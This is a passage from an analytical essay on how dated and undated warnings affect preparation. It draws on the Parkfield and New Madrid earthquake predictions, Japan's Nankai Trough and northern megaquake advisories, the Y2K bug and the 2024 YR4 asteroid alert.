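The prediction seems to have changed when people expected the danger. In Coalinga, 53% of those who answered expected the Parkfield earthquake to harm them or their family within the next few years, and 34% expected harm at some point in their lifetime. The other two towns leaned the same way. This reverses the usual pattern, in which people admit more readily to a distant earthquake risk than to a near one. It also differs from the results of Doyle and colleagues, whose participants placed the danger towards the end of the forecast window. But Mileti and colleagues had no survey from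 before 1985, and they inferred the change by comparing their results with studies of other places.

### How much the date contributed

All three towns received the same prediction with the same date, so the date cannot explain why households in Coalinga were about twice as likely to buy insurance as households in the other two. The difference probably came from experience of the 1983 earthquake.

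Mileti and colleagues tried to separate the influences with a path analysis, which uses a series of regressions to estimate each link in a chain of causes. Each link's coefficient is the number of standard deviations the outcome changes when the cause rises by one standard deviation and the other causes stay the same.

Whether people had looked for more information themselves had by far the strongest influence on preparation, with coefficients of 0.54 in Taft, 0.43 in Paso Robles and 0.51 in Coalinga. People were more likely to look if they had received the message through several channels and from several sources. Knowing somebody else who had prepared had a small direct effect in every town, between 0.11 and 0.14.

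The specificity of the warning had a similarly small direct effect in Taft (0.13) and Paso Robles (0.10), and none in Coalinga. These figures are very weak evidence about the effect of dates, because the researchers measured specificity by counting how many of 39 pieces of information a person remembered, and the time window was only one of them. They then combined this count with a question about whether scientists agreed on the prediction. Preparing for the earthquake could also have made people remember more of the warning, since a person who has just strapped down a water heater has a good reason to remember the advice to do it.

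More than half of the respondents in every town did not recall that the earthquake was due by 1993. Some of them prepared anyway, so the warning may have affected them much as an undated one would have.

The study's bigger gap is that no comparable town received the same brochure without a date. The closest comparison is the Palmdale uplift. In February 1976 the USGS reported that the ground north of Los Angeles had risen by about 25 centimetres along part of the San Andreas fault, and said that this might or might not be an earthquake precursor. It gave no date or magnitude. Nearly everyone came to expect an earthquake soon, yet the sociologist Ralph Turner and his team found little sign that households had prepared seriously. In Lima, by contrast, more than half of the population took some precautions after two American government scientists predicted an earthquake there for the summer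 of 1981. The prediction cost the city about $50 million, and the poor bore more than their share.

This pattern fits the thesis, since the warning without a date led to the least action. But the people around Palmdale also lacked an official estimate of the odds and a posted brochure telling them what to do. Los Angeles, Lima and Taft differ in so many other ways that the comparison supports the thesis only weakly.

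Interest at Parkfield also faded while the prediction was still in force. By January 1989, Red Cross staff in Taft thought the lack of an earthquake had dampened interest, and officials in San Luis Obispo County said they were struggling to keep people interested until 1993. An eight-year window has much the same problem as no date, because most of its years pass without an earthquake.

Local officials mostly responded with plans and training. San Luis Obispo County adopted a plan for responding to earthquake predictions in January 1987 and trained its department heads on it the following year. The city of Taft went further by identifying all its unreinforced masonry buildings, the type most likely to collapse, and warning the owners and occupants in person. The prediction may not have been the reason, because a 1986 California law already required cities in the most earthquake-prone parts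 of the state to list such buildings.

### The three-day alert of October 1992

The USGS and the state had also agreed on short-term alert levels based on the chance that the expected earthquake would come within 72 hours: 2.8% to 11% for level C, 11% to 37% for level B, and at least 37% for level A. Only level A required a public warning. Scientists had decided beforehand which small earthquakes or fault movements would trigger each level.

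At 10:28 p.m. on 19 October 1992, a magnitude 4.7 earthquake struck just north of Parkfield and met the condition for a level A alert. The USGS told the state's emergency office 24 minutes later, and the office alerted the counties within another eight minutes. The odds of the predicted earthquake were highest at the start and fell quickly, to about 5% by the morning of Thursday 22 October. The alert expired that night.

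For *Social Response to the First "A" Alert of the Parkfield Earthquake Prediction* (1992), Fitzpatrick and O'Brien reached the area on the second full day of the alert. They recorded more than 27 interviews, talked to many other residents and visited 13 towns. Because they did not choose people at random, they could describe what residents did but not estimate how many did it.

All the emergency organisations contacted took some action in response to the Parkfield warning. The counties opened their emergency centres, though most closed them again within 24 to 36 hours. San Luis Obispo County kept its centre open longer because it had a dedicated building and extra money from the nearby Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. The plant stopped moving fuel and secured loose equipment for all three days of the warning. Fire departments with paid crews parked their engines outside in case the fire station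 collapsed, while volunteer departments kept theirs indoors because nobody would be there to guard them. Hospitals checked their generators. Schools stayed open and practised taking cover under desks. In Coalinga, the fire chief sounded the civil defence siren for several minutes.

The main electricity company did almost nothing in response to the alert. Its job was to restore power after an earthquake, and its managers reasoned that they could not know in advance what would break. A date did not help them because they had no measure in mind that depended on it.

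Fire chiefs and police spokesmen called the alert a useful drill. Many of the firefighters and patrol officers under them thought it was a nuisance, and some doubted that anyone could predict earthquakes, but they followed the plan anyway. Because each organisation had a plan, it did not have to decide that night whether it believed the warning.

Residents bought bottled water and batteries, and some took mirrors and pictures off the walls. Shops in Coalinga ran out of supplies. Elsewhere people mostly carried on as usual. A television station offered a free earthquake survival guide to anyone who came to collect it, and by the last day it had given away about 25.

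People who had felt the magnitude 4.7 earthquake were much more likely to prepare than those who had not. Shopkeepers told the researchers that sales of water and batteries always rise after a noticeable tremor. It is therefore impossible to say how much of the response was due to the 72-hour window and how much to the shaking, and a warning without a tremor might have led to far fewer purchases.

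Fitzpatrick and O'Brien also thought that the 37% figure did more harm than good. Residents more often took it as a sign that the scientists were unsure than as a measure of their own danger. The researchers suggested leaving such figures out of public warnings and telling people only that their risk had increased. This advice conflicts with the road-salting experiment, in which adding a probability improved people's decisions. But participants in that experiment had many nights to learn what the numbers meant, while residents around Parkfield were receiving the first warning of its kind.

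### What happened when no earthquake came

When the 72 hours passed without the predicted earthquake, most residents seemed to regard the alert as an honest attempt at something difficult, and they did not accuse the scientists of raising a false alarm. A level B alert followed within days, and again no earthquake came. County officials said they would respond the same way to another level A alert, though some worried that the public would start to ignore alerts if there were too many. But the researchers left five days after the alert expired, too soon to know whether trust had suffered.

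If the chance of an earthquake at level A is 37%, then 63% of such alerts will be false alarms even when the scientists have the odds exactly right. *Earthquake Research at Parkfield, California, for 1993 and Beyond*, the NEPEC Working Group's 1994 review, noted that people would naturally associate the highest level with near certainty. It suggested a new scale on which the old level A would be only the second of five steps. A second level A alert came in November 1993, and again no earthquake followed.

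By then the original prediction had expired too. The NEPEC Working Group concluded that the model behind it had been too simple. Measurements had shown that the fault moved by different amounts in 1934 and 1966, so the earthquakes were less alike than Bakun and Lindh had assumed. The group thought the forecast should have allowed for the chance that the model was wrong, which would have widened the predicted time window. Newer estimates of the earthquake's probability were about 10% a year.

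The narrow window had also created a political problem. People had expected the experiment to end quickly, and many now thought it had failed, although Parkfield was still the most likely place in the country to record a moderate earthquake with instruments already in the ground. The USGS was under pressure to work in more populated areas instead. The review recommended continuing the experiment, partly because closing it would save only about $600,000 a year. The instruments remained in place.

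The Parkfield earthquake struck on 28 September 2004, with a magnitude of 6.0 and no short-term warning. It came nearly 12 years after the end of the period predicted in 1985. Under the revised estimate of 10% a year, a wait at least that long had a 29% chance, so the delay was not unusual. A household that relaxed when 1993 arrived would have been in almost as much danger as before.

### A date that scientists rejected

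The New Madrid fault zone, in the central Mississippi valley, produced some of the most powerful earthquakes in American history in the winter of 1811–12. Iben Browning, a business consultant and self-taught climatologist, gave even odds of another large one there within a few days of 3 December 1990. He looked for dates when the tidal pull of the sun and moon on the earth would be unusually strong.

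A group of scientists convened by NEPEC examined Browning's method and reported in October that it had no scientific basis and worked no better than guessing. His supporters claimed he had predicted the Loma Prieta earthquake, which had struck near San Francisco a year before. The group checked what he had said and found only a general statement about earthquakes somewhere in the world.

The rejection came late, after the director of an earthquake centre at a Missouri university had said that people should take Browning seriously and reporters had spread the date widely. On 26 September a moderate earthquake shook south-eastern Missouri, which must have made the prediction seem more believable, much as the tremor at Parkfield did two years later. Many people bought earthquake insurance that autumn. School districts in Missouri and several neighbouring states cancelled classes around 3 December,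 and television crews gathered in New Madrid, but the predicted earthquake did not occur.

The sociologist John Farley surveyed public opinion in the region four times, beginning before the predicted date and continuing after it, and described the surveys in *Earthquake Fears, Predictions, and Preparations in Mid-America* (1998). Many people had taken the prediction seriously in the autumn. After 3 December their fear of an immediate earthquake faded, but their preparations lasted longer, and most did not conclude that the region was safe. This is partly inertia, since a torch and a first-aid kit stay in the cupboard whether or not their owner is still worried. Insurance is a better test of continued concern because the owner has to pay for it again every year.

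Browning's prediction is in some ways better evidence for the effect of a date than Parkfield is. Scientists had known for decades that New Madrid was dangerous and had told the public so. Browning added nothing of scientific value, only a date and the publicity it attracted. It is hard to know how much of the effect came from the publicity, but reporters would hardly have travelled to New Madrid for an earthquake due at some point in the next 50 years.

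The school closures also show what can happen when officials face a predicted date without a plan. In California, qualified scientists gave at least a 37% chance of an earthquake within three days, and the schools stayed open and ran drills. The Paso Robles schools had decided in advance not to close for a 72-hour warning. In Missouri, each school district had to decide for itself while parents were threatening to keep their children home. Closing was easier because students would miss only a day or two of lessons, and no superintendent wanted to have kept schools open if an earthquake struck.

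### Southern California's 30-year probabilities

In 1995 the Working Group on California Earthquake Probabilities, a panel of scientists, estimated an 80% to 90% chance of an earthquake of magnitude 7 or more in southern California before 2024. Although the warning had an end date, it was undated for most practical purposes, because a family cannot keep up temporary precautions, such as taking mirrors off the wall, for 30 years.

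The danger was hardly smaller than at Parkfield. A probability of 80% to 90% over 30 years is 5% to 7% a year at a constant rate, more than half the revised figure for Parkfield. A magnitude 7 earthquake also releases about 30 times as much energy as a magnitude 6 earthquake, and the magnitude 7 earthquake threatened a region with millions of people.

No school district cancelled classes because of it. Scientists and officials did take the opportunity to publish a preparedness handbook for residents, much as the state had done with its brochure. Yet the share of Californian homeowners with earthquake insurance fell over the following decade. This probably had more to do with the Northridge earthquake, which had struck Los Angeles in January 1994, than with the lack of a date. Insurers who had lost heavily in the earthquake then offered policies that cost more and covered less. Any preparation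 that did take place is also hard to attribute to the probabilities, because residents had just seen buildings and motorways collapse.

The forecast gave almost no guidance on timing but proved correct, unlike the two that gave a date. An earthquake of magnitude 7.1 struck the Mojave Desert in October 1999, within five years of the forecast but far enough from any city to do little damage.

A date clearly made a difference to measures that people can keep up for only a few days, such as parking fire engines in the street, halting work at a nuclear plant or canceling classes. Nobody does these things because an earthquake may come within 30 years. A date also seems to have prompted purchases that people had been putting off, such as water, batteries and, for a minority, insurance. These purchases would have been just as sensible in any other year, so the date served mainly as a reminder, and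 a tremor was at least as effective at reminding people.

A date did much less to prompt expensive, lasting protection. In the three towns near Parkfield, between 83% and 94% of respondents did not strengthen their houses, even after an official prediction that gave a date and a 90% probability and came with printed instructions. This suggests that a missing date is not the main obstacle to such work. California's biggest programme of this kind was not prompted by a prediction. After the Northridge earthquake damaged several hospitals, the state passed a law in 1994 that required hospitals to strengthen or replace their weakest buildings. Legislators did not know when the next earthquake would come, so they set deadlines for the work, the last in 2030.

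## Three kinds of earthquake warning in Japan

Unlike California's hospital law, a 1978 Japanese law assumed that scientists could announce a great earthquake shortly before it struck. The government abandoned that assumption in 2017. Since then, residents and tourists have received three kinds of warning: an official probability covering 30 years, week-long official advisories, and a comic book that named July 2025. The evidence covers both officials and the public.

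### The law that relied on a prediction

In 1976 the seismologist Katsuhiko Ishibashi argued that a great earthquake could strike the Tokai region, south-west of Tokyo, at any time, because the fault beneath Suruga Bay had not broken in the great earthquakes of 1944 and 1946. Japan passed the Large-Scale Earthquake Countermeasures Act two years later. The Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA) watched the region with instruments that detect tiny changes in the shape of the ground. If they showed that the fault had begun to slip, the prime minister could declare a warning, though none ever did. Trains would stop, banks and schools would close, and people would leave the most exposed parts of the coast. The scheme resembled the Parkfield alert levels, except that the response was far more disruptive and officials expected near-certainty.

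Lasting preparation continued in Tokai despite the hope of a prediction, since a companion law of 1980 subsidised work such as strengthening schools. The harm may have been greater elsewhere. Manabu Hashimoto, a former director of Kyoto University's Disaster Prevention Research Institute, told The Japan Times that the government's focus on Tokai had led people around Kobe to think an earthquake was unlikely there, before the one that killed more than 6,000 people in 1995.

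A government working group concluded in 2017 that seismologists could not predict an earthquake reliably enough to justify such a shutdown. The act is still in force, but in November of that year JMA replaced its Tokai bulletins with more cautious notices covering a much longer stretch of coast. Ohtani and Hayashi, in *Effectiveness Evaluation of the Nankai Trough Earthquake Extra Information*, describe the new system as a policy decision about what to do when seismologists can say nothing further.

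### A probability for the next 30 years

The Nankai Trough is an undersea trench that runs about 800 kilometres along Japan's Pacific coast, where one tectonic plate slides under another. A government team estimated in 2013 that a magnitude 9.1 earthquake there could kill up to 323,000 people and cost more than 220 trillion yen (about $1.5 trillion), according to the Associated Press (2024).

The government's Earthquake Research Committee has calculated the odds with what Science Japan calls the "time-predictable model". The further a fault slips, the more strain it releases, and the longer the next earthquake should take to come. The committee judged the slip by how far the ground rose at Murotsu, a port on the island of Shikoku. The port rose by about 1.8 metres in 1707, 147 years before the next great earthquake, and by about 1.2 metres in 1854, 92 years before the one after that. Both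 intervals imply that strain builds up each year by the equivalent of 12 or 13 millimetres of uplift. The 1946 earthquake raised the port by about 1.15 metres, so the next one should come after about 88 years, in the mid-2030s.

The committee allows for variation around that date and calculates the probability of an earthquake in the next 30 years, given that none has happened yet. This estimate rose from 60–70% in 2013 to about 80% in January 2025, according to Xinhua's *Japan govt panel raises Nankai Trough megaquake probability to 80%* (2025). The hazard rate in this model grows with time, so the official warning gets stronger with each year that passes without an earthquake.

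But three measurements of uplift are an even shorter record than the one behind the Parkfield forecast. In September 2025 the committee acknowledged that they were weak evidence and widened its estimate to between 60% and 94.5% or higher, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Revises Nankai Trough Megaquake Probability* (2025). The Asia Business Daily explained that the historical documents are ambiguous and that construction work may have altered the ground near the port. A second calculation, which left out the uplift and relied mainly on the intervals between earthquakes, gave 20% to 50%. The committee published both ranges because it found it hard to choose between them. Takeshi Sagiya, a professor at Nagoya University, had already told The Japan Times that without the speculative models the figure might be 30% or lower.

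The mayor of Shizuoka called the two ranges "extremely confusing", Tokyo Weekender reported. But the choice between them hardly matters for decisions about lasting protection. Even 20% over 30 years is about 0.7% a year, roughly nine times the annual probability above which delay cost more than it saved in the sea wall example. The costs in that example were invented, but the choice of range would change the decision only if a real project were very poor value.

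The government has acted without waiting for a better estimate. Its revised disaster plan aims to reduce deaths by 80% and to require earthquake-resistant buildings by 2035, according to The Star's *Japan alerts on megathrust earthquake amid rising Nankai Trough seismic activity* (2025). The coastal town of Kuroshio, where the official worst case is a 34-metre tsunami, has built evacuation towers. The height of the wave is more useful than the date to a town planning a tower. This fits the laboratory finding that groups cope better with an unknown deadline than with an unknown target.

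Households had prepared too. In July 2023, before JMA had ever issued an advisory, Ohtani and Hayashi found that 53% of respondents in seven prefectures had stored water for a disaster and 42% had stored food. Near Parkfield, at most about a quarter of respondents had stockpiled supplies after a dated prediction. The comparison is biased in Japan's favor, because the Japanese figures include everything people had ever stored and earthquakes are much more common there. Still, these figures give little support to the idea that people need a date before they will store water.

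### The one-week advisory of August 2024

Since 2019 JMA has had three levels of notice for the Nankai Trough. The lowest means scientists are still analysing something unusual. The highest follows an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more, and the government would then ask people in the most vulnerable areas to evacuate. The middle level, usually translated as "megaquake advisory", follows an earthquake of at least magnitude 7.0 in the zone where a larger one might start. Toda, Stein and Sevilgen (2024), in *Japan's magnitude 7.1 shock triggers megaquake warning. How likely is this scenario?*, trace this rule to 2011, when a magnitude 7.3 earthquake preceded the magnitude 9.0 Tohoku earthquake by two days.

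On 8 August 2024 a magnitude 7.1 earthquake off the southern island of Kyushu met the condition, and JMA issued its first advisory, for the agreed period of one week. Government guidelines put the chance of a magnitude 8 earthquake in such a week at about 0.4%. An 80% chance over 30 years is about 0.1% for an ordinary week, so the risk had roughly quadrupled but was still tiny. At Parkfield, even the lowest alert level required a 2.8% chance within three days, and officials did not have to tell the public about alerts at that level.

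Toda and colleagues doubted that the risk had risen even that much. Similar earthquakes had struck the same area in 1931, 1961 and 1996, probably without setting off a great one, and this one had added very little stress to the part of the fault that broke in 1946. If it had struck that part, they would have supported an advisory or even the highest alert. They also noted that the danger declines gradually rather than dropping when the week ends. A trigger lets officials act without losing time to arguments about each earthquake, but it also stops them from using what they know about a particular one.

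A risk of 0.4% can justify some temporary measures. At that risk, the alert in the earlier example would be worth $2 billion a week, twice its cost, but an evacuation costing ten times as much as the alert would not be worth the money. The Japanese government took roughly this middle course, asking people to carry on with their daily lives, check their preparations and be alert for an earthquake.

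In response, Prime Minister Fumio Kishida cancelled a four-day trip to Central Asia, and the national fire agency told 707 municipalities to review their response measures and evacuation plans. Of the 571 municipalities that answered the Cabinet Office's questionnaire (*南海トラフ地震臨時情報を受けての防災対応に関するアンケート結果*, 2024), 65% said they had known something about the system but had been unsure how to respond, and only 22% said they had known it well and responded quickly.

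Nearly 70% of the municipalities still set up an emergency headquarters or a similar body, and about 80% checked that they could reach their staff. Only five issued evacuation notices. The seaside resort of Shirahama closed its outdoor hot springs for a week and cancelled its annual fireworks, while other towns went ahead with theirs after planning escape routes. One city cancelled its next few events but kept its fireworks on 10 August. It expected them to draw the biggest crowd of the period, so it would have cancelled them first if safety had been its only consideration.

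Municipalities and firms mostly asked the government for clearer instructions. Some also wanted it to reconsider the length of the period and announce its end more plainly. Tourism businesses complained that customers had cancelled out of anxiety although there was nothing specific for them to do.

One city made good use of the advisory after it had expired. From 22 August, staff working in pairs visited about 2,400 people at home, showed them the local hazard map and discussed how they would escape. About 1,300 of them drew up a personal evacuation plan.

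### What households did that week

The University of Tokyo's Center for Integrated Disaster Information Research surveyed 9,400 people online between 9 and 11 August, while the advisory was in force. The Japan Times reported that 83% had heard of the advisory, but only 19.7% had checked supplies such as food and water, 8.1% had made sure furniture would not fall over and 2.1% had changed their travel or leisure plans. Even a small percentage of people changing their plans can hurt a resort, and hotels in the hot-spring city of Matsuyama received hundreds of cancellations.

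Most of these people did very little, even though they had a date and believed in the danger. In the areas officially at risk, three-quarters of respondents to the same survey had thought an earthquake would follow, and 30% had expected a large one, so their inaction did not come from knowing how small the risk was.

Ohtani and Hayashi repeated their 2023 survey a few days after the advisory ended. In the seven prefectures, 24.7% of respondents had done nothing at all in response, not even look for information. About a quarter had checked their stocks of food or fuel, and 14.5% had bought more. The changes since the previous year were modest:

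| Household preparation | July 2023 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Stored drinking water | 52.7% | 64.6% |
| Stored food | 42.0% | 52.1% |
| Packed an emergency bag | 36.5% | 46.5% |
| Stored emergency toilets | 23.7% | 31.7% |
| Secured furniture | 32.5% | 36.9% |
| Live in a building with adequate earthquake resistance | 38.5% | 37.4% |

The advisory probably caused only part of the increase, because a major earthquake on the Noto Peninsula had killed hundreds of people that January. Ohtani and Hayashi concluded that the advisory had done little to improve preparedness.

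They also asked what people had wanted to know on hearing about the advisory. Around 40% wanted to know what it was, and similar shares wanted to know why JMA had issued it and what they should do. Only about a quarter wanted to know how long to keep taking precautions. This is mild evidence that instructions mattered more to people than timing, but the authorities had already announced the one-week period, so fewer people may have needed to ask about it.

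Television was the most common source of information, so broadcasters had much of the responsibility for explaining the advisory. One told the Cabinet Office that it had worked by trial and error, because it had to avoid both playing down the higher risk and causing alarm that might devastate tourism. *How the Media Should Prepare for Nankai Trough Earthquakes* (Yamamoto, Furusawa and Nakayama, 2025) describes how the research institute of NHK, the public broadcaster, ran its own online survey about the advisory and held a symposium with other media on how to prepare for the next one.

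### Two more advisories in the north

Japan has had a similar system since December 2022 for the trenches off Hokkaido and the Sanriku coast, where the 2011 earthquake struck. JMA issued the first advisory there on 9 December 2025 and the second on 20 April 2026, each after an earthquake of moment magnitude 7.4 (a measure of how much the fault moved). No great earthquake followed either advisory.

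The official notice for the second kind of warning, the Cabinet Office and Japan Meteorological Agency's *北海道・三陸沖後発地震注意情報について* (2026), gives the basis for the odds. Between 1904 and 2021 the world had 1,529 earthquakes of magnitude 7.0 or more. In 19 cases, or about 1%, an earthquake of magnitude 7.8 or more followed within a week and within 500 kilometres. The chance in an ordinary week is 0.1%.

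Sixteen of those 19 came in the first three days, so the tendency to expect danger late in a forecast window is particularly misleading here. In August 2024, however, just over half of Ohtani and Hayashi's respondents either never felt any heightened danger or stopped feeling it within three days. Their response roughly matched the risk, although it would usually be a sign of complacency.

The northern instructions were more concrete. Residents of 182 municipalities were to keep an emergency bag with them and stay ready to flee at any hour, while work and business continued. Miyagi Prefecture's *北海道・三陸沖後発地震注意情報に関する東北大学（災害科学国際研究所）との協働調査* (2026) reports a survey of 8,892 residents after the first of these advisories. The share who understood what such an advisory meant rose from 27% to 49%. The prefecture found no serious disruption, but residents followed some advice much more than other advice.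 All respondents used an official smartphone app, so they were probably better informed than their neighbours.

In June 2026 an earthquake off Iwate shook the ground harder than the one in April, but JMA issued no advisory because the moment magnitude was 6.8, just below the threshold. At Parkfield, people who had felt a tremor were the most likely to prepare. A magnitude threshold can therefore leave people without an advisory when they are most willing to listen.

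The Cabinet Office has since revised its guidelines for the northern system. The revision, *『北海道・三陸沖後発地震注意情報防災対応ガイドライン』の改訂*, gives fuller advice on what to do and recommends deciding on a response in advance. But local authorities and firms must still decide for themselves how to balance safety against normal business, although some had asked for a uniform answer after 2024.

### A comic book that named a month

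The April 2026 notice also included a reminder that the government never announces that an earthquake will happen on a particular day. The reminder was warranted because a comic book had recently persuaded many people to avoid Japan.

In *The Future I Saw*, the artist Ryo Tatsuki collected her dreams. The first edition, from 1999, mentioned a great disaster in March 2011, and the book became famous after the Tohoku earthquake struck that month. A new edition in 2021 added a dream about July 2025, in which the seabed between Japan and the Philippines erupts and causes a tsunami three times as high as the one in 2011. Japan Fact-check Center's *Will a Major Earthquake Strike Japan in July 2025?* found no scientific basis for the claim and quoted JMA's advice to treat predictions of an exact date and place as misinformation. Tatsuki said she was "not a prophet".

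The rumour spread furthest in Hong Kong. Japan had received a record 3.9 million foreign visitors in April 2025, but in May arrivals from Hong Kong were 11% lower than a year earlier, according to Dawn's *Manga doomsday prediction spooks tourists to Japan* (2025). One Hong Kong travel agency said its Japan business had halved, but the fall in arrivals is a better guide to the overall effect in May. Bookings for July, the feared month, may have fallen further. Several airlines cancelled flights, and Greater Bay Airlines said it would suspend its route to Tokushima, in western Japan, from September, after the feared month had passed.

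No disaster struck Japan in July, although believers could point to a massive earthquake off Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula on the 30th. On 25 August, Takamatsu Airport told the city council that passenger numbers from Hong Kong had not recovered and that airlines had not restored any of the flights they had removed (SoraNews24, 2025). The low numbers do not prove that people still feared the prophecy, because tourists could not return on the removed flights and airlines set their schedules months ahead. Readers of the story also suggested summer heat and a weak Chinese economy as causes.

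The prophecy's appeal, like that of Browning's prediction for New Madrid, did not come from science. The official probability of about 80% had been public since January, yet it did not prevent April's record. Tourists were right not to cancel over it, since the chance of a great Nankai earthquake during a week's holiday is about 0.1%. But because the prophecy gave a date, believers could easily avoid the predicted danger by postponing their trips to a safer month, which they could not do with an undated warning. One Hong Kong resident who often visited Japan said he might delay his trip until after September.

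### Cost, audience and instructions

Tourists could easily act on the prophecy by going to Thailand instead, or to Japan in October, whereas a resident of Kuroshio would have to be away from home and work for a month. The travel figures don't cover how Japanese residents behaved that July, so they don't show whether the date would have moved people who had more to lose by acting on it. The prophecy is therefore limited support for the idea that a date matters more than evidence.

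The 2024 advisory is better for comparing precautions with different costs, because everyone received the same one-week period. Water storage rose by 12 percentage points and secured furniture by four, while the share of people in earthquake-resistant buildings did not rise. Since the period was the same for every precaution, it cannot explain these differences, but cost and lead time can. Nobody can rebuild a house in a week, so even a family that took the advisory seriously had no reason to start because of it. Cost doesn't explain why only 5% of respondents moved to a safer part of the house to sleep, which the government recommended and which is free. Many may not have heard the advice, or may have thought it did not fit with carrying on as normal.

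Instructions matter less when the response is obvious. Frightened tourists could cancel their holidays without guidance, but municipalities did not know whether to close beaches, even with an official warning and a clear period.

The best time for an expensive, lasting measure may depend more on when people move house than on when an earthquake is expected. In both of Ohtani and Hayashi's surveys, about 70% of respondents said that they would make earthquake resistance a priority if they moved. They may not do so, but choosing a stronger building when moving anyway should cost much less than rebuilding an old one.

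## Three threats with a known date

If a missing date stops people from acting, a reliable date should prompt them to act. The earthquake cases are a poor test of this, because the dates at Parkfield and New Madrid were wrong and Japan's official advisories lasted only a week. Three other threats are better tests: a computer fault due on 1 January 2000, an asteroid that might have hit the Earth on 22 December 2032, and the year when the main reserve of US Social Security, the public pension system, will run out. The evidence from these cases is about governments and firms, but researchers have also studied whether American voters give officials a reason to prepare.

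### The Year 2000 bug

Computer memory was very expensive in the 1950s and 1960s, so programmers stored years as two digits, writing 65 for 1965. In 2000 the year would become 00, and many programs would read it as 1900. A bank's computer might then miscalculate the interest on a loan. Engineers also worried about embedded chips, the small processors inside equipment such as medical devices and power stations. The programmers had expected the problem to disappear as people replaced their computers, the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem explained in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (1999).

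Anyone could have worked out the date decades ahead, but organisations did most of the repairs between about 1995 and 1999, according to the Senate committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). A decision maker who only compares costs would start a job that takes a few years at roughly that point. Some organisations started dangerously late. The Senate did not set up its committee until April 1998. In February 1999, ten months before the deadline, the committee found that the federal emergency agency's contingency plans were still drafts and that many company boards thought the problem too technical to need their attention. About 120 countries sent delegates to the first United Nations meeting on the bug in December 1998. John Koskinen, who led the American government's effort, later testified that "probably half of" the delegates "weren't sure why they were there". By the second meeting,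 six months later, nearly all of the more than 170 countries attending had begun a serious national effort.

The US Commerce Department estimated that American government and business spent about $100 billion preparing for the Y2K computer problem, or roughly $360 per resident. Other estimates for the country ran as high as $225 billion. The federal government itself spent about $8.5 billion. To encourage companies to share what they had learned, Congress passed a law in 1998 that limited their liability for good-faith statements about their readiness.

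The deadline helped because nobody could postpone it. Computer projects usually run late, but the Senate committee noted that this one forced managers to keep strict timetables. But firms also had a strong reason to pay for the work. A bank that did not fix its software would have damaged its own business on a day when its customers and the press were watching for mistakes. It could not leave the work to its competitors, whereas a player in the group games could hope that the others would fill the fund. The financial regulator also took action against brokers that failed to report how ready they were.

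### Whether the money was wasted

Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Some American health insurance payments were late, a few credit card companies billed customers twice, and a spy satellite system worked less well for a time. People reported hundreds of such faults, but none caused serious disruption. The committee concluded that the spending had been necessary.

Two facts in its own report suggest otherwise. The United States had spent more per head than countries such as Italy, Spain and Russia, yet no country suffered a major failure. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2% to 3% of embedded chips to fail, but tests at the end of 1999 pointed to a failure rate of 0.001%.

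The comparison between countries is weaker than it looks. Less computerised countries had less to repair, and those that started late could use tools that American organisations had already paid for and learn from their experience. Many set their computers' clocks back, which only postponed the problem, or had staff ready to run equipment by hand. Some also kept quiet about their faults. On the website of the international coordination centre, 32 countries, including Britain and Germany, reported no incidents, although reliable news services had reported some there. Senator Robert Bennett, the committee's chairman, said many people abroad had been too embarrassed to talk about their problems, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*.

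Bennett's committee had spent nearly two years urging people to act, so it was not a neutral judge. But the faults that remained after the repairs show that the software problem was real. The search for faulty chips is harder to defend in hindsight, though the reassuring tests came too late to save much money. Once a known date passes, everyone can see whether a disaster happened, but they can't tell from that alone whether the preparations prevented one.

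### An asteroid with a date and a small probability

Astronomers using a telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. It was probably between 40 and 90 metres across, and an object at the upper end of that range could cause blast damage up to 50 kilometres from where it hit. Astronomers soon knew that if it struck the Earth, it would do so on 22 December 2032, the day of its closest approach. They did not know its path precisely enough to say whether it would hit.

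Space agencies had already agreed on what should happen in such a case. The purpose, according to SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* (2018), was to define a credible threat in terms of things that astronomers can observe. SMPAG, the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, brings agencies together to plan how they might deflect an asteroid. A sister body, the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), watches for dangerous objects. The thresholds are triggers, and each starts a different response:

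- IAWN issues a warning if an object larger than about 10 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting the Earth.
- SMPAG starts planning possible space missions if the chance is above 1%, the object is larger than 50 metres and the impact could come within 50 years.
- Governments start preparing on the ground if the chance is above 10%, the object is larger than 20 metres and the impact could come within 20 years.

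The last two follow a draft by SMPAG, but IAWN used the same 10% figure in 2025.

The probability of impact passed 1% on 27 January 2025. Two days later, IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) put it at 1.3%. This was the network's first formal warning about any asteroid, and the UN's Office for Outer Space Affairs passed it on to member states. SMPAG's steering committee met by video and decided it was too early to act. The asteroid was estimated to be 40 to 90 metres in size, so it was unclear whether it met the 50-metre condition for planning a mission.

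At a meeting in Vienna on 4 February, IAWN (2025) also decided to issue its next formal notice if the probability rose above 10%, fell below 1%, or was still above 1% when the asteroid faded from view around April. Astronomers began asking for time on the largest telescopes in case they needed it. NASA and the European Space Agency (ESA) published coordinated information at the same time, so the public was less likely to face conflicting figures.

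The probability peaked at 3.1% on 18 February and was below 1% by the 21st. On 24 February, IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) put it at 0.004% and gave the all-clear.

When an asteroid comes close and misses, it is normal for the estimated chance of a hit to more than double and then collapse, even if nobody has made a mistake. Suppose astronomers know only that the asteroid will pass somewhere along a line 80 times as long as the Earth is wide, and every point on the line is equally likely. The chance of a hit is one in 80, or about 1.3%. Better observations shorten the line to 32 Earth widths. If the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to one in 32, or 3.1%, although the asteroid has not changed course. When further observations shorten the line again and leave the Earth outside it, the chance falls almost to zero.

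IAWN had prepared people for this in its first notice by saying that the probability could climb to "a couple tens of percent" but would more likely drop below 1%, so it had no prediction to retract. The Parkfield scientists, who had announced a 90% chance of an earthquake by 1993, were in a much weaker position when none came. IAWN's all-clear also included three maps of the asteroid's possible positions, drawn on 27 January, 18 February and 23 February.

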